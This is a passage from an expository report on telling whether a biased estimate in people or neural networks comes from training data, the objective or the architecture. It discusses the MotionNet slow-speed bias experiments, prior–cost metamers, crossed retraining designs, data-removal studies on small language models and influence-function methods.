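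Straub and colleagues recommend varying the uncertainty only between conditions where one can assume that the prior or the cost stays fixed. This assumption may fail, since people might learn a new prior if faint targets tend to be nearer than clear ones, or stop caring about small errors once they can barely see the target.

Other kinds of noise can also mislead an investigator. Acerbi and colleagues simulated a task in which people see two flashes and try to reproduce the interval between them. The experiment had two conditions, one with intervals of 494 to 847 milliseconds and the other with intervals of 847 to 1,200. They compared how well four designs would recover the prior:

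| Design | Chance of recovering the prior best |
|---|---|
| Both ranges of intervals, 500 trials each | 6 percent |
| Short intervals only, 1,000 trials | 13 percent |
| Both ranges, with feedback that rewards only near-exact answers | 2 percent |
| Both ranges, with the noise in people's hand movements measured separately | 79 percent |

Sensory noise and motor noise both make responses more variable, so it was hard to estimate how much of each there was. Sensory noise determines how strongly the prior should influence responses, so misestimating it distorts the recovered prior. In the standard design, the recovered prior was usually much too narrow. Measuring motor noise separately mostly solved this problem. Stricter feedback made the recovered prior less accurate. The responses contained little information about how narrow the loss was, and when the loss was in fact narrow, this uncertainty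 badly distorted the prior. Acerbi and colleagues therefore advise caution about claims that people in such tasks use a particular loss, unless someone has checked it independently.

Their second case, which concerns the slow-speed prior, is more encouraging. They simulated observers who estimated the speed of patterns at high and low contrast, with twice as much internal noise at low contrast. When they fitted the width and asymmetry of the loss along with the prior, they still recovered the prior's shape fairly accurately. This held even when they allowed for observers being mistaken about their own noise, though the estimates of some of the noise levels were then too low. The result supports earlier studies that inferred a slow-speed prior from people's judgments. However, those studies asked people to choose the faster of two patterns, while the simulated observers did the simpler task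 of estimating a single speed. The simulation also assumed that the observers' prior stayed fixed during the experiment, although real observers who estimate speeds soon adapt to the ones they are shown.

Artificial networks are easier to test in some ways, because their weights stay fixed between conditions unless someone trains them further, and the developer usually knows the training loss. But a network may not act like an ideal observer on inputs much fainter than those it was trained on. Its training never penalised it for wrong answers to such inputs, so its responses depend largely on how it was built, and the investigator may mistake the result for a prior. Even a correctly recovered prior would not show where the network got it.

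### Switching people between equivalent pairs

Such ties can also be useful. In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) investigated whether people who behave like Bayesian observers actually keep track of a prior and a cost. Such people might instead learn by trial and error which response works best for each sensation, without representing how common each stimulus is or how much each error costs. After enough practice, both kinds of learner would respond the same way.

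Sohn and Jazayeri solved this by switching people from one combination of prior and cost to another with exactly the same best responses. They call such combinations metamers, after the physically different mixtures of light that look like the same colour. Someone who has only learned which responses work has no reason to change after the switch. But someone who represents the prior and the cost separately has to revise both, and will respond differently for a while if they revise one faster than the other.

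The cautious observer and the observer with the exponential prior form such a pair at a noise level of 1, where both subtract 1 from every measurement. Suppose a person has learned the exponential prior and the squared error, and the experimenter then makes all speeds equally common and penalises overestimates more heavily than underestimates. Before the change, the person answers 9 to a measurement of 10. The answer rises to 10 if the person learns the new prior first, because neither the prior nor the cost then lowers the estimate. It falls to 8 if the person learns the new cost first, because the old prior and the new cost both lower the estimate. In either case, the answer returns to 9 once the person has learned both. A trial-and-error learner would answer 9 throughout.

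Sohn and Jazayeri applied the method to two tasks that researchers had traditionally explained with Bayesian theory. People's behaviour supported the Bayesian account in the interval-timing task but not in visuomotor rotation, where people have to adjust to a cursor that moves at an angle to their hand. A Bayesian model can therefore predict responses well in a task where people may not be using a prior and a cost at all. For the rotation task, it might be a mistake even to ask whether people have a prior or a cost in mind, although the frequencies and penalties they met in practice could still have shaped their responses.

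The method needs two combinations that require the same responses from the person being tested. To calculate them, the experimenter needs a good estimate of the person's noise, since a pair that matches at one noise level may not match at another. The person must also have finished learning the first combination before the switch, or ordinary improvement with practice could look like the revision of a prior or a cost. And if a person revised both the prior and the cost at rates that cancelled out, the responses would stay the same and the test would wrongly suggest trial and error.

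The same switch would reveal little about an ordinary trained network. If the network is flexible enough to have learned the best response to every input, the average slope of its loss is zero under both combinations, so further training on the new one would not change it on average. It would look like a trial-and-error learner, and its behaviour would not show which combination had trained it. A less flexible network might change a little, because the new combination alters how often each input occurs and therefore which of the network's remaining errors matter most. Only counterfactual retraining would show whether the data or the objective produced the bias. Under the cautious observer's loss, for example, networks would learn to subtract 2 from a measurement if they were trained on exponentially distributed speeds, but only 1 if all speeds were equally common.

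## Retraining a motion network to find the source of its slow-speed bias

People see a faint moving pattern as slower than a vivid one moving at the same speed. The best-known explanation is that they expect things to move slowly. Rideaux and Welchman trained a network that made the same error, although slow motion was no more common than fast motion in its training data. They then retrained it on altered images to find the cause. They also attributed the error to the data, but to a statistic other than how common slow motion is.

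### The slow-speed prior

Seriès and Seitz credit Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) with introducing the slow-speed prior as a single explanation for many motion illusions. Their prior was a bell curve centred on zero speed, like the one in the first section's example. It affects faint patterns most because measurements of them are noisiest. Such a prior improves the observer's estimates on average in a world where most objects are still or slow.

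The same prior explains an illusion of direction. When a narrow, tilted rhombus moves to the right, people see it moving to the right at high contrast but diagonally downwards at low contrast. Each edge reveals only the motion at right angles to itself, so noisy measurements of the edges are compatible with many velocities. The diagonal velocity that people report is slower than the true one, so the prior makes it more probable. Seriès and Seitz add that a similar prior may operate in touch, where taps at two points on the skin can feel like a series of taps travelling from one point to the other.

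Stocker and Simoncelli (2005), in *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception*, measured the prior instead of assuming its shape. Two people judged which of two drifting striped patches moved faster. The reference patch moved at 1 to 12 degrees per second, and the other patch's contrast ranged from 5 to 80 percent. The speed at which a faint patch seemed to match a vivid one gave the bias, and the smallest speed difference they could reliably detect gave the noise. If the loss is squared error, the formula for attraction to a prior uses the bias and noise to give the slope of the log prior at each speed.

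For both people, the recovered prior was roughly proportional to speed raised to the power −1.4, so doubling the speed made it about 2.6 times less probable. This decline is much gentler at high speeds than that of a bell curve. The prior is difficult to check against the speeds that reach the eye, because those depend on the movements of the observer's body, head and eyes as well as on the scene.

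### The design of MotionNet

An artificial network avoids this difficulty because its developers choose every speed it encounters. Rideaux and Welchman made 64,000 sequences from 200 greyscale photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes. Each six-frame sequence showed part of a photograph sliding past a window of 32 by 32 pixels. They made 1,000 sequences for each combination of eight directions and eight speeds from 0.8 to 3.8 pixels per frame. Their network, MotionNet, learned to identify each sequence's direction and speed.

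MotionNet has one convolutional layer with 128 filters, each covering 6 by 6 pixels and all six frames. Each filter calculates a weighted sum of the pixels and adds an offset that is the same for every image. If the total is negative, the filter outputs zero. The output layer has 64 units, one for each combination of speed and direction. Each unit calculates a weighted sum of the filters' outputs and adds its own offset, and softmax then turns the 64 totals into probabilities. Training minimised the cross-entropy loss.

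On new sequences, MotionNet chose the right combination about 80 percent of the time, compared with 1.56 percent for random guessing. It was right about half the time on clips from a film showing the view from a moving car, which contained more complicated motion than its training sequences. To get a continuous estimate of speed, Rideaux and Welchman found the most active output unit, fitted a bell curve to the activity of all the units for that unit's direction, and used the position of the peak.

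They then tested MotionNet on stripes moving at 2.5 pixels per frame, and its speed estimates fell as they lowered the contrast. The network also reproduced the rhombus illusion. At low contrast, its estimate of a narrow rhombus's direction became diagonal, while its estimate for a wide one stayed correct, as happens in people.

### How low contrast lowers the estimate

Lowering a pattern's contrast brings every pixel closer to mid-grey. The weighted sums shrink in proportion, but the offsets stay the same. If one ignores the offsets in the first layer, each output unit calculates

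total = contrast × (weighted input at full contrast) + offset

Suppose fast-moving stripes at full contrast give a "fast" unit a weighted input of 10 and a "slow" unit a weighted input of 6. The slow unit also has an offset of 0.2, while the fast unit has none. At full contrast the totals are 10 and 6.2, so the fast unit is more active. At 4 percent contrast they are 0.4 and 0.44, so the slow unit is more active.

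Rideaux and Welchman found offsets of this kind in the network. Averaged over directions, the output units' offsets fell almost linearly as their preferred speed rose, with a correlation of −0.99 across the eight speeds. In the first layer, filters that mainly fed slow units also had offsets that favoured slow speeds.

Rideaux and Welchman traced these offsets to a property of still photographs. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in brightness, since they often belong to the same object. When a photograph slides slowly past the window, little new material comes into view in six frames, so the brightness varies less than when the photograph moves quickly. They measured this variation as the standard deviation of brightness over all pixels and frames, which they called spatiotemporal contrast. It rose with speed in 5,000 sequences.

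The correlation was only 0.19, so speed accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in contrast. The researchers also measured it with a smaller window and with speeds of up to 16 pixels per frame, so the relation may be even weaker in the sequences that trained the network. But an offset can exploit even a weak relation, because it changes the answer little for a vivid sequence and a lot for a faint one, which is slightly more likely to be slow.

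In the observer model, this relation belongs to the likelihood, because it concerns how probable a faint image is at each speed. The slow-speed prior concerns how common each speed is, regardless of the image. This report counts both as part of the training distribution. Rideaux and Welchman accept that a Bayesian model could include their account, and object only that earlier models assumed the wrong source of prior knowledge.

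### Changing one statistic at a time

If the relation between speed and contrast causes the bias, reversing the relation should reverse the bias. Rideaux and Welchman tested this by raising the contrast of the slow sequences and lowering that of the fast ones before training new networks. In further retrainings they altered how similar neighbouring pixels were, or how common each speed was:

| Change to the training sequences | Result |
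|---|---|
| Relation between speed and contrast reversed | Offsets favoured fast speeds (correlation +0.95), and estimates rose at low contrast |
| Images blurred, so that neighbouring pixels were more alike | Offsets favoured slow speeds more strongly |
| Images sharpened, so that neighbouring pixels were less alike | Offsets favoured slow speeds less strongly |
| "Slow world", with slow speeds twice as common as fast ones | Estimates still fell at low contrast |
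| "Fast world", with fast speeds twice as common as slow ones | Estimates still fell at low contrast |

The first result is the most convincing, because the bias reversed even though the photographs, speeds and directions stayed the same. The blurring and sharpening results support the earlier step in the explanation, from the similarity of neighbouring pixels to the offsets. Together these retrainings are good evidence that the relation between speed and contrast causes MotionNet's bias.

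They are weaker evidence that the frequency of each speed does not matter. Suppose a learner's only input is whether a sequence is faint, and 30 percent of slow sequences are faint but only 10 percent of fast ones. If slow and fast sequences are equally common, a faint sequence is slow three times out of four. With two fast sequences for every slow one, it is still slow three times out of five. With five, it is slow only three times out of eight, so the best guess changes to "fast". A ratio of two to one may have been too small to overcome the effect of contrast.

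It was also small compared with the prior that MotionNet was meant to challenge. Speed increases by a factor of 4.75 between 0.8 and 3.8 pixels per frame, and Stocker and Simoncelli's recovered prior falls by a factor of almost nine over a range that wide. Rideaux and Welchman note that changing the frequencies must alter what the network learns to some extent. Training networks on increasingly lopsided distributions would show how large that effect is and whether it can reverse the bias.

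The slow-speed prior also needs noise to have an effect, and MotionNet's pixels and units have none. A faint pattern therefore contains as much information about speed as a vivid one, and an ideal observer would estimate both correctly. The network makes an error because its few layers do not fully separate speed from contrast. Adding noise to the training images would make faint patterns harder to judge even for an ideal observer, which would allow a fairer test of whether the frequency of speeds contributes to the bias.

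The test patterns were also much fainter than those in the human experiments, with contrasts of 0.2 to 4 percent, or 0.15 to 0.5 percent for the networks trained with the reversed relation. Rideaux and Welchman explain that altering the contrast of the training images changed the range in which the bias was clearest. That is reasonable, but the difference in contrast means that the size of the network's bias cannot be compared directly with that of the human bias.

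Rideaux and Welchman used the same approach to find out why more of MotionNet's filters are tuned to horizontal and vertical motion than to diagonal motion. Every direction was equally common in training, so the frequency of directions could not have caused this bias. The results with rotated photographs suggested that the images caused it but, as in the study of orientation bias, did not show which directional feature of the images was responsible.

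To answer that question, the researchers ran a second set of retrainings, replacing the photographs with moving dots of random size and brightness. The dots had no preferred orientation, and the filters' preferences became evenly distributed. The researchers then stretched the dots to four times their width, either along the horizontal and vertical axes or along the diagonals. Each time, the filters came to favour the axes along which the dots were stretched. These images contained no horizons, trees or shadows, so the orientation of the shapes is enough to produce the preference.

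### The test on people

A network's error can resemble a human one but have a different cause. Rideaux and Welchman tested whether people's slow-speed bias depends on contrast or on uncertainty in general by making speed harder to judge without making the pattern fainter. Eight people watched two patches of drifting stripes for 700 milliseconds and chose the faster one. The reference patch had a contrast of 50 percent. The other patch was the same kind of pattern, had a contrast of 10 percent, or changed speed randomly from frame to frame while keeping the same average speed.

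The two accounts make different predictions for the variable patch. If people rely on a prior for slow speeds, anything that makes their measurements less reliable should make motion look slower. If they rely on a relation between speed and contrast, the variable patch should look about as fast as a steady one, because its contrast is unchanged.

Low-contrast patches looked slower, as usual (p = 0.002). The experiment detected no bias for variable patches (p = 0.176), although people's judgments of them were more scattered than for low-contrast patches. The bias was also significantly larger for low-contrast patches than for variable ones (p = 0.008). This difference is better evidence against the slow-speed prior than the null result alone, because the prior predicts a larger bias for variable patches if greater scatter means greater uncertainty.

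The null result is weak. The researchers chose a sample of eight people to detect an effect as large as the known effect of contrast, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. The average shift for variable patches was 0.53 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the reported test statistic, of about −0.3 to 1.4. That range includes both no effect and a large one. The experiment therefore rules out a contribution from a speed prior only if it is large enough to explain most of the difference between the conditions.

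A defender of the prior can also question whether scattered judgments mean uncertain measurements. People might see the speed clearly at every moment but give more attention to some moments than to others. Their judgments of a variable patch would then differ from trial to trial because they would sample different speeds, but each measurement would be precise, so a prior would have little effect. The experimenters measured the scatter of people's choices, which may differ from the width of the likelihood on a single trial. Asking people how confident they were, or varying the reliability of the motion in several other ways, would help separate these possibilities.

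Some of those other ways do make motion look slower. *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains* (Rideaux and Welchman, 2021) studied displays in which some dots move together and the rest move in random directions. People underestimate the speed of the dots that move together, and so did the new network. Contrast does not explain this bias, but the bias does not require a slow-speed prior either. The random movements cancel out, so a system that averages over all the dots gets a lower speed. A bias that appears when motion is unreliable therefore does not by itself establish a slow-speed prior. The patch with variable speed avoids this problem because averaging its speed over time gives the correct answer.

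Some experiments suggest that fast patterns look faster when their contrast is reduced, although other researchers dispute this. A prior for slow speeds gives no obvious reason for this effect, and Rideaux and Welchman acknowledge that their relation between speed and contrast does not either. An older theory explains it by two channels in the visual system, one for slow motion and one for fast, with low contrast silencing whichever channel responds more weakly. Rideaux and Welchman found no such division in MotionNet.

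### Evidence that people learn a speed prior

The most direct support for the idea that the frequency of speeds matters to people comes from training studies. In one, watching fast-moving lines for several days reversed volunteers' slow bias. MotionNet, by contrast, kept its slow bias in the "fast world", where the share of fast sequences was doubled.

Sotiropoulos (2014), in *Acquisition and Influence of Expectations About Visual Speed*, followed up this work and found that the changed expectation lasted for at least a week and carried over to lines of other orientations. It may not extend to very different displays, where people seem to return to a default expectation. *Need for (expected) speed* reports a similar but faster effect, in which the speeds people saw in one block of an experiment influenced how they perceived motion in that block. If people can learn expectations that apply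 only in certain settings, these experiments show that a speed prior can be learned, but not that the default prior was learned in the same way.

Training people on fast motion could also change two statistics. If the fast lines are faint, volunteers learn both that high speeds are common and that low contrast goes with high speed. Either lesson would make faint lines look faster. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to vary how often each speed appears while keeping contrast unrelated to speed, as Rideaux and Welchman tried to do with their networks.

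Everyday experience has a less consistent effect. Sotiropoulos compared keen video-game players, who often see fast motion, with people who did not play, and found that speed priors depended more on sex than on gaming. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which people's priors reflect the speeds they have seen. However, the players were not randomly assigned to gaming, and they spent much of their time away from the screen.

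Peripheral vision shows a clearer link between experience and expectation. When people walk forward, the scene flows outwards from the point they are looking at, so peripheral vision receives a lot of outward motion. If people learn priors from experience, they should expect outward motion there instead of slow motion. Zhang, Kwon and Tadin, in *Illusory Movement of Stationary Stimuli in the Visual Periphery*, showed five people stripes 40 degrees from where they were looking. Stationary stripes seemed to drift outwards, and stripes moving inwards at up to 7 degrees per second could look stationary.

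The illusion grew stronger as the experimenters shortened the display, which made the motion harder to judge. The stripes' peak contrast stayed at 99 percent throughout, so the bias grew with uncertainty even without a drop in peak contrast. The control isn't perfect, because the eye adds up light over time and a very short display may have a weaker effect than its peak contrast suggests. But a general tendency for low contrast to signal slow motion could not make a stationary pattern appear to drift outwards. The result supports learned priors for motion, but it doesn't show that the slow bias in central vision comes from one.

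In 2022, recordings of neurons also supported the slow-speed prior. Zhang and Stocker's *Prior Expectations in Visual Speed Perception Predict Encoding Characteristics of Neurons* reanalysed the choices of four people who had each compared the speeds of striped patches in 5,760 trials. The analysis assumed efficient coding, with the square root of the Fisher information proportional to the prior. With this constraint, the fitted prior was roughly proportional to 1/speed for all four people, whereas earlier, less constrained models had given very different priors for different people.

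Zhang and Stocker then calculated how precisely 480 neurons in the middle temporal area of macaque monkeys encoded speed. This area responds to visual motion, and Rideaux and Welchman named MotionNet's output layer after it. If coding is efficient, the neurons' precision should vary with speed in the same way as the prior, and it did. When Zhang and Stocker replaced each person's fitted prior with the one calculated from the neurons, the model predicted that person's choices about as well as before.

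Part of this match is only weak evidence about the slow-speed bias. People's smallest detectable difference in speed grows roughly in proportion to the speed. Under the efficient-coding assumption, a prior proportional to 1 divided by speed produces this pattern, but so do neurons that measure speed on a logarithmic scale. Behaviour and neurons would therefore agree fairly closely even if people had no bias at low contrast. The model is better supported by the fact that the same prior also accounts for the bias, without a separate adjustment for each speed.

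But that success depends on the loss. Zhang and Stocker assumed the observer reports the most probable speed. If they had kept their efficient coding but used a squared-error loss, the repulsion from common values would be twice as strong as the attraction towards them, according to the formula in the section on objectives. Faint patterns would then look faster, the opposite of what people see. Zhang and Stocker acknowledge a different combination of coding constraint and loss might fit the data with a different prior, though they consider it unlikely because the match is so close.

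The effect of contrast also remains untested, because the recordings do not cover several contrast levels. Rideaux and Welchman's explanation predicts that neurons tuned to slow speeds have more background activity than those tuned to fast speeds, matching the pattern of offsets in MotionNet. They cite some evidence for this but say they had seen no systematic test. Recording the same neurons at rest and at several contrast levels would test their mechanism more directly than fitting another prior to people's choices.

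Both explanations could be true. According to Zhang and Stocker, measurements of speeds in natural scenes all find more slow motion than fast, despite using different methods. Natural images also link slow motion with low spatiotemporal contrast, so a brain that learns from its surroundings could use both statistics. In MotionNet, the second was enough to produce a slow-speed bias. Results from this one network cannot establish how much each contributes in people, and the relation between brightness and speed does not explain the slow-speed illusions of touch.

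### The objective in both explanations

Every retraining of MotionNet changed the sequences but kept the same loss. The study therefore separates the effects of two statistics of the data, the frequency of each speed and the pairing of speed with contrast, but does not separate the effect of the data from that of the objective. Since doubling an example's weight in the loss has the same average effect as showing it twice, the "slow world" and "fast world" results also indicate what would happen if the loss gave some speeds up to twice the weight of others, but not what would happen with a different kind of loss.

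The network that Rideaux and Welchman built in 2021 estimated horizontal and vertical velocity as two numbers, and its training minimised the squared error of both. For an ambiguous sequence, the best answer under this loss is the average of the possible velocities. Suppose a pattern is known to be moving at 3 pixels per frame, but its direction is equally likely to be 60 degrees above or below rightward. The vertical components cancel and the horizontal components average 1.5, so the best estimate is rightward motion at 1.5 pixels per frame, half the true speed. If the sequence gave no information, the best estimate would be zero, even though the slowest training sequence moved at 0.8 pixels per frame.

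With cross-entropy, the best response to a completely uninformative sequence is to give each of the 64 combinations a probability of 1/64, which favours no speed. But the squared-error loss can produce a slow bias when direction is uncertain, even if slow speeds are no more common than fast ones and contrast is unrelated to speed. This might contribute to the 2021 network's low estimates for partly random dots, which Rideaux and Welchman attribute to averaging the signal with the noise.

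Comparing the two networks cannot show how much the loss matters, because the 2021 network also had an extra layer, half as many filters and different training sequences, and its published tests did not include low-contrast stripes. The architecture needs testing too. Without offsets, halving a pattern's contrast would halve every total in MotionNet and leave the same output unit the most active, so the relation between speed and contrast could not bias its choice of speed in this way. The training images determined the direction of the bias only in a network whose architecture let contrast affect its answer, and under a loss that nobody varied.

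## What retraining on altered data can and cannot establish

How much a retraining experiment like the MotionNet study proves depends on its controls and on which combinations of ingredients the investigator tries.

### The procedure and its controls

Suppose a classifier too often mistakes dogs on snow for wolves, and an investigator suspects the cause is the many training photographs of wolves on snow. Before retraining, the investigator chooses a measure of the bias, such as how much more often the model calls a dog a wolf on snow than on grass. If the choice is made after retraining, it is usually possible to find some measure that changed. The measure also has to track the error itself, which the shape-bias ratio did not always do.

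The investigator then changes one feature of the photographs, for example by replacing the snow behind the wolves with grass, and trains several networks from different random starts on each version. Comparing the average bias scores reduces the effect of chance. If the score varies between starts with a standard deviation of 0.05, four networks per version give the difference between the averages a standard error of about 0.035. A fall of 0.40 would then be unmistakable, but a fall of 0.04 could easily be chance.

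Pasting grass into photographs also leaves cut edges and odd lighting, which might change the model's behaviour on their own. A control should therefore alter the data just as much without changing the suspected statistic. The investigator could use the same tool to replace the snow behind each wolf with different snow. If the bias falls after retraining on the grass images but not on the new snow images, the editing did not cause the fall.

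A bias that stays the same after retraining is harder to interpret than one that changes. The suspected statistic may be irrelevant, but the edit may also have been too weak, or the measure too insensitive. A positive control addresses these possibilities by producing the bias on purpose, which shows that the network can have it and that the measure can detect it.

### Producing a bias on purpose

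Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) used a positive control in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* to study objects shaped like animals, such as a cow-shaped cup. Higher visual areas of the human brain represent these objects much like animals, whereas standard image-recognition networks group them with ordinary objects. The researchers took AlexNet, already trained on ImageNet, and trained only its last two layers further. They made two versions, both trained on the same images to sort animals and ordinary objects into two categories. The first version learned to put the animal-shaped objects with the animals, and the second learned to put them with the ordinary objects.

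They tested the networks on 99 new images, a third of them animals, a third animal-shaped objects and a third ordinary objects. For every pair of images they calculated 1 minus the correlation between the network's two outputs, which is low when the network treats the images alike. They then correlated these results with two ideal patterns, one treating animal-shaped objects as animals and the other treating them as objects:

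| Network | Match with "animals" pattern | Match with "objects" pattern |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet trained on ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Tuned to group animal-shaped objects with animals | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Tuned to group animal-shaped objects with objects | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Tuned to separate animals from objects, with no animal-shaped objects | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Tuned to separate faces, bodies and objects | 0.01 | 0.48 |
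| Trained on repainted images, to favour shape over texture | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Trained on categories more typical of daily life | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Given feedback connections | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| CLIP, trained to match images with text | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The second row is the positive control. AlexNet can evidently show the human-like bias with suitable training, which makes the failures in the rows below more informative. The tuned network also matched recordings from the front part of the higher visual areas better than the original AlexNet (a correlation of 0.18 versus 0.08).

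The control supports some of these failures better than others. When a network has only two output units, the correlation between two outputs is always 1 or −1, so the measure records only whether the network put both images in the same category. The second and third rows are therefore close to a test of whether the networks learned their labels and could apply them to new images. They are weaker evidence on whether the measure would pick up a subtle bias in a network with hundreds of output units. Duyck and colleagues found similar but smaller effects in the layer before the output. They also had only one network for each condition, and their significance tests reflect variation between images, not between training runs.

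Producing a bias by retraining on altered data identifies a sufficient cause, which may not be the actual one. Duyck and colleagues think people most likely learn to see animal-shaped objects as animals in childhood, when they encounter many such toys. But they accept that the bias could have evolved, since missing a predator is more dangerous than mistaking an object for one. In that case the cause would be a loss that penalizes the two errors unequally, and the tuning experiments did not vary the loss. The two versions trained on the same images differed only in the answers paired with those images, which are part of the training data. The researchers suggest simulating unequal penalties in future work.

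### Varying the data and the objective together

To compare the data with the objective, an investigator has to vary both, which requires a crossed design. Suppose four sets of networks have these average bias scores, invented for illustration:

| | Original objective | New objective |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| New data | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The new data lower the score by 0.40 under either objective, and the new objective lowers it by 0.10 with either data set. Together they lower it by 0.50, the sum of the two effects, so on this scale it is reasonable to attribute 0.40 to the data and 0.10 to the objective. The remaining 0.10 comes from something that neither change affected, perhaps the architecture.

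The scores could also look like this:

| | Original objective | New objective |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| New data | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Now either change alone lowers the score by 0.50. Crediting each with that amount gives a total of 1.00, but both changes together lower the score by only 0.50. Averaging over the order in which the changes are made gives each cause 0.25, but that figure would mislead a developer into expecting new data to remove half of the effect, when it would remove all of it. The bias requires both causes, so dividing it into shares has no useful meaning. In Kalai and colleagues' account of hallucination, likewise, gaps in a model's knowledge lead to confident falsehoods only if the scoring rewards guessing.

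A simple calculation distinguishes the two cases:

joint effect = (both original) − (only objective new) − (only data new) + (both new)

This is 0 in the first table and 0.50 in the second. It combines four averages, so measuring it as precisely as a single difference takes twice as many networks in each cell.

Whether the objective's effect depends on the data can also depend on the scale. If the scores in the first table are rates, the investigator could convert them to odds, as in the formula for a habit learned by reward. The new objective then divides the odds by 1.5 with the original data and by 2.25 with the new data, so its effect now depends on the data. No change of scale can remove the joint effect in the second table, where the new objective changes the score with one data set but not the other.

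Changing only the data or only the objective can also miss both causes. If either one is enough to produce the bias, the bias score might be 0.60 with the original data and objective, 0.60 after changing either one alone, and 0.10 after changing both. An investigator who tried only the single changes would see no effect and wrongly rule out both causes. The new objective also has to do more than reweight the examples, since reweighting would amount to a second change of data.

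### When an edit does too much or too little

Changing a single statistic is difficult in practice. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the text that supports particular facts. For each fact that a model trained on Wikipedia had learned, they removed every sentence that named both things involved, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that named only one of the two if that name was fairly rare. If the name was common, such as France, they kept those sentences because removing them would have changed the whole collection too much.

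Even so, the edit affected other facts. The model chose each answer from a list of candidates, and with fewer mentions of Warsaw in the training data, Warsaw became a weaker candidate in questions about other capitals. The retrained model could then correctly choose Prague for the Czech Republic when the original had not. Measuring only overall accuracy would have mixed this improvement with the loss of the removed facts.

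The experiment also shows that a model can relearn what an investigator has tried to remove. The original model had learned 20.5 percent, or about 660, of the 3,221 facts that had reasonable support in Wikipedia, and the retrained model learned 17.3 percent. The drop is small partly because the retrained model learned about 160 facts that the original had not. It missed 261 of the facts the original had learned, so about 400 of those, or three in five, survived the removal of the sentences that seemed to support them.

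Some supporting sentences probably escaped the filter because they referred to a person or place in an unexpected way. The model may also have guessed from which answers are generally common, or inferred a fact from related ones. When a model can use other evidence like this, retraining shows that the removed examples were not necessary, but they may still have taught the original model the fact. Chance may also explain some of the gains and losses, since Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model from only one random start. A second model trained on the full text would have shown how many facts are gained or lost without any filtering.

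Grammatical patterns were easier to remove. Words such as "anymore" normally need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". The largest model preferred the grammatical sentence 86 percent of the time. When trained without sentences of this kind, it did so 54 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Other patterns seem to have more indirect support. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Misra and Mahowald, whose models learned phrases like "a beautiful five days" without seeing any, apparently from related constructions. They also cite a contrary result from Oba and colleagues, whose models learned to use invented words from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

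Investigators usually retrain small models because large ones cost too much, but the effect of editing the training data can depend on model size. Sindlinger and colleagues' smallest model, trained on 68 million tokens, chose correctly between sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" 58.1 percent of the time. Removing the relevant sentences from its training data raised this to 61.7 percent. The model had hardly learned the pattern, so the removal had little to undo. In models trained on at least 1.3 billion tokens, the same removal reduced accuracy to about chance. Anyone who tested only the smallest model would have concluded that the sentences did not matter.

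*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that data influence models consistently across scale. If so, small models can help predict how editing the data would affect a large one. But a cause sufficient to produce the bias in a small model may not be what produced it in the large one, which had other data and other opportunities to learn it. With language models, investigators can partly avoid this problem by keeping a large model's pretrained weights and replacing only the instruction data used afterwards.

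### Estimating the effect of an example without retraining

Testing every example by removal would take as many training runs as there are examples. Influence functions estimate the results from a single trained model. For a model trained on n examples,

change in behaviour if one example is removed ≈ (1/n) × (slope of the behaviour) × (1/curvature) × (slope of the loss on that example)

The slopes measure how the behaviour and the loss vary with the model's weights. The curvature measures how sharply the average loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values, and so how far removing a training example will shift them.

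Suppose a model has one weight, which is also its output, and is trained on the values 2, 4, 4, 6 and 14 with half the squared error as its loss. The loss is lowest at the average, 6. There, the slope of the loss on the last example is 6 − 14 = −8, and the curvature is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 14 will change the output by −8/5, or −1.6. Retraining on the other four values gives 4, a change of −2. The prediction is slightly off because the formula extrapolates from a tiny reduction in the example's weight in the loss to its complete removal.

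In a network with millions of weights, the curvature matrix is too large to invert directly. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which it rarely does. Researchers therefore use approximations. The crudest ignores the curvature and checks only whether the training example and the test input would push the weights in similar directions. A better one, K-FAC, estimates the curvature layer by layer.

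*MAGIC* computes the influence function exactly, by working backwards through the whole training run and adding up how each example's weight at every step affected the final output. Its developers tested it and earlier methods by removing random sets of examples, retraining the model each time, and correlating the predicted ranking of the losses with the actual one. When they removed 1 percent of the data, *MAGIC*'s correlation was 0.96 for training an image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning a language model with 2 billion weights. The best earlier methods reached only about 0.25 for the image classifier and did no better than guessing for the language model. *MAGIC*'s predictions were less accurate when the developers removed 20 percent of the data. The method also takes three to five times as long as training the model, and the investigator has to repeat the calculation for every test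 input.

These correlations are weaker evidence about systematic bias than they seem. Removing a random 1 percent of the photographs leaves about 99 percent of those showing wolves on snow, so the model still learns to associate the two. To attribute the bias, an investigator needs to know what happens when all of those photographs are removed. As *Daunce* (2025) explains, the test score also assumes that a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences. This assumption can fail when the training data contain two copies of a useful photograph, because removing either one may change almost nothing while removing both changes a great deal.

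Sindlinger and colleagues tested approximate influence functions on whole regularities. They asked how many of the ten examples that a method ranked highest contained the grammatical pattern or fact in question, using only cases that the model had learned with the relevant sentences and not without them. The best results were:

| Pattern or fact | Share of the top ten that contained it |
|---|---|
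| "There are few cars", but not "There are all cars" | up to 86 percent |
| Words that need a negative, and the word order of questions | up to 51 percent |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 30 percent |
| Facts, in a collection of openly licensed text | 35 percent |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26 percent |

An ordinary keyword search did better on "himself" and "herself", where all of its top ten examples contained the pattern. But an example without the pattern may still deserve a high rank, since a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For facts in Wikipedia, two thirds of the examples that K-FAC ranked highest mentioned only one of the two names, and 19 percent mentioned both. Some of the examples with only one name may have contributed, given how many facts survived the removal of those with both. The test measures whether a method finds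 relevant examples, but it does not compare the predicted size of an effect with the result of retraining.

### Learning from many retrained models

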